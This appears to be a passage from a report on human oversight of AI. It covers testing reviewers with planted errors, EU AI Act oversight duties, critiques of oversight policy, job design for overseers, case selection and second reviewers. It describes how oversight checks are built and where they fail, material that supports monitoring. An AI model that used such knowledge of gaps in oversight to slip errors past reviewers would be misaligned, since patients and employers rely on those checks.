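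Before planting errors in the team's ordinary work, the employer should measure the team's best performance. Each overseer reviews two batches of 100 outputs, 20 of them with subtle errors, and earns a worthwhile reward for accuracy. She has no time limit for one batch and the usual time for the other. Half the team starts with the timed batch, so practice doesn't favour either condition. The employer then compares both results with the share of subtle planted errors the team catches in its ordinary work over two months.

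Suppose the team catches 80% of subtle errors without a time limit, 70% with one and 40% in ordinary work. The 20% missed without a time limit reflects limited capability, or errors that nobody could see in the output. The next 10 points are due to lack of time, though a gap of that size is only just distinguishable from chance. Most of the remaining 30 points probably reflect lower effort, but some arise because errors are much rarer in ordinary work than in the batches, which makes people less ready to flag them. Comparing *d′* as well as hit rates would show how much of the gap is due to this reluctance.

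If effort seems to be the problem, the employer can test a remedy by giving half of the team a bonus one month and the other half the next. It needs about 350 planted errors, or just under two months' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the hit rate from 45% to 60%. It could test a course in a similar way, but training can't be undone, so the half that waits has to serve as the comparison. This team can't settle whether the effects of training and rewards multiply, because that would require nearly 5,000 planted errors, which would take ten people about two years.

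The plan suits what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs before those outputs do harm. It would not work for someone who watches for a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy over weeks, because the employer would have to plant a trend in the data to test her and could do so only a few times a year.

### What the measuring costs

The test takes little of each overseer's time. If a review takes two minutes, each overseer spends about 40 minutes a month on planted errors and most of a working day on the two test batches. Writing realistic errors takes longer, and the employer has to keep writing new ones because overseers will learn to recognise the old ones and tell each other about them. The software must also remove every planted error after the overseer's decision, whether or not the overseer caught it, because a false finding left in a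 patient's record would be worse than most of the errors the test is meant to prevent.

Overseers can game counts of flagged outputs and opened files as easily when the counts are used to measure capability and motivation as when a bonus depends on them. Detection rates for planted errors are harder to fake, provided the employer also counts false alarms and the errors resemble the AI's real mistakes. If the planted errors have a recognisable style, overseers may search for that style and look less closely at everything else, so their scores will rise while they miss more real errors.

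Secret tests can also damage trust. An overseer who discovers her employer has been feeding her false outputs may reasonably wonder what else it is hiding, and her resentment could weaken the motivation the employer set out to measure. Airport screeners know that they will be shown artificial threats, but not when. An employer can likewise announce the tests, explain their purpose, and tell each overseer straight after a planted error whether she caught it. Announcing the tests will probably make overseers more attentive, which is a drawback only for measurement.

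The extra information from more intrusive methods tends not to justify the loss of privacy. Eye tracking or continuous screen recording could show whether someone looked at the right part of a scan, but it would also record much about her that is unrelated to finding bleeds. The employer can learn most of what it needs to know from planted errors and a list of opened files, without recording her face, eye movements or conversations.

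The greatest risk to staff is that a manager treats a monthly score as reliable. Suppose ten overseers are equally good, and each catches 60% of planted errors in the long run. If each sees 20 planted errors a month, there is about a 74% chance that at least one of them scores 45% or less in a given month. Managers who reprimand the lowest scorer every month will mostly be punishing bad luck. They would do better to publish only team results, and to show individual results only to the overseer concerned until she has seen at least 100 planted errors.

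## What do laws and employers ask of overseers, and what could they change?

An employer who finds that its overseers could catch more errors than they do must decide what to change. In the European Union, the AI Act will settle part of that decision. Article 14 mainly binds the provider (the company that develops an AI system), and Article 26 binds the deployer (the organisation that uses it). In the radiology example, the provider is the maker of the scanning tool and the deployer is the hospital.

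### What the AI Act requires

Both articles cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14(4) requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to do five things (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 26(2) lists what people must have for a deployer to assign them to oversight (European Commission, *Article 26*).

| Provision | What the overseer needs | Belongs chiefly to |
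|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | To understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies | Capability and opportunity |
| 14(4)(b) | To stay aware that people tend to over-rely on AI output | Capability |
| 14(4)(c) | To interpret the output correctly, with the tools available | Capability and opportunity |
| 14(4)(d) | To disregard, override or reverse the output | Opportunity |
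| 14(4)(e) | To stop the system safely | Opportunity |
| 26(2) | Competence and training | Capability |
| 26(2) | Authority and support | Opportunity |

None of these provisions concerns motivation directly. The provision on awareness of over-reliance, or automation bias, comes closest, but a radiologist who understands automation bias can still fail to open the scan. In a flight simulation study published in 2000, Skitka's group tested training about automation bias. The training made people less likely to follow a false instruction from an automated aid, but no less likely to miss an event that the aid failed to signal. Radiologists face this second kind of error when a scanning tool overlooks a bleed.

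"Support" is the vaguest word in Article 26(2). A broad reading would include breaks and a reasonable caseload, which affect how hard people try. But Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The hospital therefore largely decides how many scans each radiologist reviews, how long her shifts are and what she is paid for.

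If a trained radiologist with full authority to override the tool approves every scan without reading it, the hospital has arguably still met Article 26(2). It might breach Article 26(1), which requires deployers to take measures to ensure they follow the provider's instructions for use. A provider could therefore get closer to regulating effort than the Act does, by writing into those instructions that a radiologist must open every scan or must not review more than a certain number per hour.

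Neither article applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed both. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a private hospital that buys a scanning tool in 2027 and never has it redesigned may never have to comply. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

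The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened a broader duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers explain in the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to choose overseers with the necessary competence.

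According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), rules already in force in South Africa, Uganda, Bahrain, Argentina and elsewhere also call for a person to take part when AI drives a decision, but they go into less detail than the AI Act. Someone who lacks the skill, time and motivation to check anything can satisfy a rule that merely requires a person to take part.

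### Do the rules ask for the impossible?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that the policies assume, without testing it, that people can do this job, and that the evidence suggests they can't. He argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as useless, because having an overseer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he would require them to show evidence that their form of oversight works and to submit that evidence to public review.

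The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, similarly warns that deployers and the people affected may wrongly assume that a system with human oversight will always perform reliably.

The workers in Beck's trial caught most of the figures with wrong digits, so Green's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that people can't oversee AI at all. The reasons people fail also matter. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his remark that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, and adds that people may not be good at the decisions in question. An employer can fix the first problem with more staff, but may not be able to fix the second.

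Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that overseers may have harmful incentives as well as lack competence, so institutions should expect them to fail and build in checks on them. This is a more useful starting point than Green's for an employer who has already decided to use AI, because it treats the overseer as one fallible part of a system.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the duty to make overseers aware of over-reliance is hard to enforce. They also object that the Act places this duty mainly on providers, although over-reliance also depends on the context in which people work. For example, the maker of a scanning tool can display a warning, but the hospital decides whether to reward staff for working quickly. Gaube and colleagues write that employers undermine their own overseers, for example by setting productivity targets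 that reward quick acceptance of AI output. They also warn that when oversight fails, designers and organisations may shift the blame onto the individual overseer.

Hallsworth makes the broadest complaint, that the Act contains nothing about whether overseers will have the skill, attention or motivation to do the job, or how long they could keep it up. He is wrong about skill, since Article 26(2) requires competence and training. He is mostly right about attention, because the Act covers awareness of over-reliance, but an overseer can be aware of it and still not stay alert. He is right about motivation and endurance.

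### What a law could require instead

Lawmakers have good reason not to mention motivation, because an inspector can't observe it and a duty to be motivated would give an overseer nothing definite to do. But a law can regulate the conditions that affect attention and effort. Under EU aviation security rules, airport staff who screen cabin baggage may not normally view X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a stretch, and must then stop for at least 10. The rule works whether their attention would otherwise fade from exhaustion or boredom.

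A law can also require evidence that human oversight works. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should make tests of human oversight mandatory. Its authors ran an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. If experience doesn't reliably teach people to spot bad advice, regulators can't assume that a long-serving overseer is competent.

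*How to Test for Compliance* describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which cost more and have to fit the context. Some employers lack even a good checklist. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies Article 26(2). A chart may show who has authority, but not whether that person can recognise an error or has time to look for one.

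Empirical tests need not be very expensive. Suppose a regulator required a team to show, with 95% confidence, that it catches more than half of the errors planted in its work. A team that actually catches 60% would need about 150 planted errors for an 80% chance of passing. The ten overseers in the last section would see that many in about three weeks. It is harder to decide who writes the errors and where to set the pass mark. An employer that wrote its own errors could pass by making them obvious, and a pass mark that suits wrong digits in a table would be far too strict for faint bleeds.

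The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which would be a natural place to describe such tests. To pass, an employer would have to find out whether its overseers fail for lack of skill or lack of effort, so the test itself would not need to determine this.

### Designing the job around the overseer

Employers can change much more than the law requires. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked how to make oversight work more engaging as well as more effective. They held four workshops, each with three people who had graded students' work in computer science or psychology. Each group met twice, for two hours each time.

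In the first session, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed how they approached the job and what would have helped. In the second session, each group built a paper model of the screen it wanted to use.

Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired, and one felt guilty about taking points away from students. Another concentrated on students the AI might have failed unfairly and enjoyed the work more than the others did.

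On reflection, all the groups preferred to check a selection of answers. They wanted to check extreme cases, such as answers with no points or full points, because they expected the AI to do worse on them. But they also discussed picking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. An overseer who chooses cases this way may be motivated and still miss most of the errors. Looking only for unfair fails also misses errors, because it leaves overly generous marks in place.

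Faas and colleagues combined these findings with SMART, a model of work design named after five qualities of good work. The result is a list of twelve points for designers to consider:

| Quality | Points to consider | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills, a meaningful contribution | A separate area for students close to failing |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI, understanding one's role, feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
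| Autonomous | Choice of when to work, choice of method | Options to sort and group the answers |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues, with those affected and with the AI | A "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers |
| Tolerable | A manageable load, no conflict between roles | A request for the AI to regrade, instead of regrading by hand |

Some of these points conflict. A count of unchecked answers gives people feedback, but it can also push them back into checking everything. One group wanted an AI that looked like a penguin and danced when a good answer appeared. Faas and colleagues note that a human-like or animal-like AI might meet people's need for company but also make them rely on it too much.

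Two groups removed the button for accepting each mark, to stop themselves from regrading every answer. That might suit someone checking a grading system as a whole. Removing a similar button would be a bad idea for a radiologist, who has to take responsibility for each patient's scan, and it would leave her employer with less of a record of what she had checked.

The study proposes ideas but does not show that any of them works. Faas and colleagues did not compare the proposed screens with ordinary ones or measure whether they helped people catch more errors. The twelve participants, aged 20 to 32, did the job for 20 minutes, while professional overseers may do it for years. Faas and colleagues suggest that satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, but acknowledge that the effects of their proposals on overseers still need to be tested.

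### Variety, feedback and the power to stop

Much the same is true of other proposals for changing the job. Most have a plausible rationale and some indirect evidence, but no direct test on people who oversee AI:

| Change | Intended effect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how many AI systems one person watches | Prevents exhaustion | Hallsworth cites a survey report suggesting that productivity may fall from about four AI tools upwards |
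| Set aside time for other work, or rotate staff | Relieves boredom and fatigue | Argued for, with support from research on fading attention |
| Have staff regularly do the task without AI | Preserves capability | Argued for; Jain's raters improved with practice, but they were not recovering a lost skill |
| Tell overseers what they caught and missed | Builds skill and shows that checking matters | Airport screeners get such feedback; its effect on AI overseers is untested |
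| Arrange mentoring and contact with colleagues | Restores professional meaning | Argued for |
| Let overseers stop the system on their own authority | Makes checking worthwhile | Follows from the incentive models; untested |

A single measure can provide both rotation and practice. A radiologist who reads scans without the AI tool one day a week gets a break from checking its output and keeps up her skill. The hospital loses some of the time the tool was supposed to save, which may explain why such schemes appeal more to researchers than to managers.

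Giving people authority to stop a system does little good if they get into trouble for using that authority. Suppose a radiologist suspends an AI tool whenever she sees a one-in-five chance of a serious fault. Even if she judges the odds perfectly, four out of five stops will be false alarms. If her manager questions her after each one, she will wait until she is nearly certain, and more faulty outputs will reach patients. The employer has to decide how many false alarms it will accept and tell her. Article 26(5) requires the employer to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the risk is serious enough, so it has an interest in hearing about possible faults early.

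### Fewer checks, better chosen

The change to the job with the most evidence is directing people to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Jain's team and Agarwal's team both got their best results this way, although people in both experiments only judged whether statements were true.

Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, and an overseer has time to check 100 of the outputs properly. She detects 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks. If she picks the 100 at random, they will contain about two errors, and she will catch 1.6 on average. If she instead checks the 100 outputs on which the AI is least confident, and these contain half of the errors, she will catch eight on average.

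Like predictable weaknesses, better selection of cases eases the contracting paradox, because each check is more likely to find an error. It should also make the work less dull, since the overseer finds an error in about one case in 12 instead of one in 60.

The other ten errors are missed, and nobody will know about them unless someone also checks a random sample of the confident outputs. The number of missed errors depends on how well the AI's confidence tracks its mistakes, which it hardly did on Xu's deception tasks. A hospital using a scanning tool would also want people to check the cases where an error would do the most harm, even if the tool is confident about them.

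Choosing which cases to review works only when the AI produces separate outputs that can wait. Gaube and colleagues note that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting AI agents, and that limits on what these systems can do may need to be set before deployment.

### A second reviewer

Adding a second person is an obvious safeguard against one person's lapse. Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires it for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these settings could lead to someone being detained.

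Two people who work independently can do very well. If two radiologists each inspect 90% of scans and detect 80% of the bleeds in the scans they inspect, each catches 72% of all bleeds, and together they catch 92%. But the first may take less care because she expects the second to find whatever she misses, and the second may take less care because she assumes that a scan the first approved is probably fine. If each inspects only 45% of scans, together they catch 59% of bleeds, less than the 72% that one careful radiologist would catch alone. The pair does better than one careful radiologist only if each inspects more than about 59% of scans.

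Gaube and colleagues encountered this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system. By writing down who was responsible for what, they found that two designated overseers could each leave the responsibility to the other.

In the flight simulation from 2000, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated aid failed to signal, and just as likely to follow its false instructions. But the crews watched the same display together, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who work separately, as Article 14(5) requires.

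Having two people review separately does not help when both lack the same knowledge, which is probably why majority votes made Jain's fact-checkers only a little more accurate. An employer gains more from a second reviewer with different expertise. For example, a neurologist who knows the patient's symptoms can add more to a radiologist's review than another radiologist can.

To keep reviewers independent, an employer can hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has recorded her own, and score each of them separately on planted errors. It can also stop telling the first reviewer which cases will get a second look. These measures are plausible, but people have only argued for them in AI oversight, not shown that they work. An employer could test them by having one reviewer check half of the AI system's outputs and two reviewers check the rest, with the same kinds of planted errors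 in both halves. If the pairs catch hardly any more errors than the single reviewer, the second salary would be better spent on giving one reviewer more time per case.
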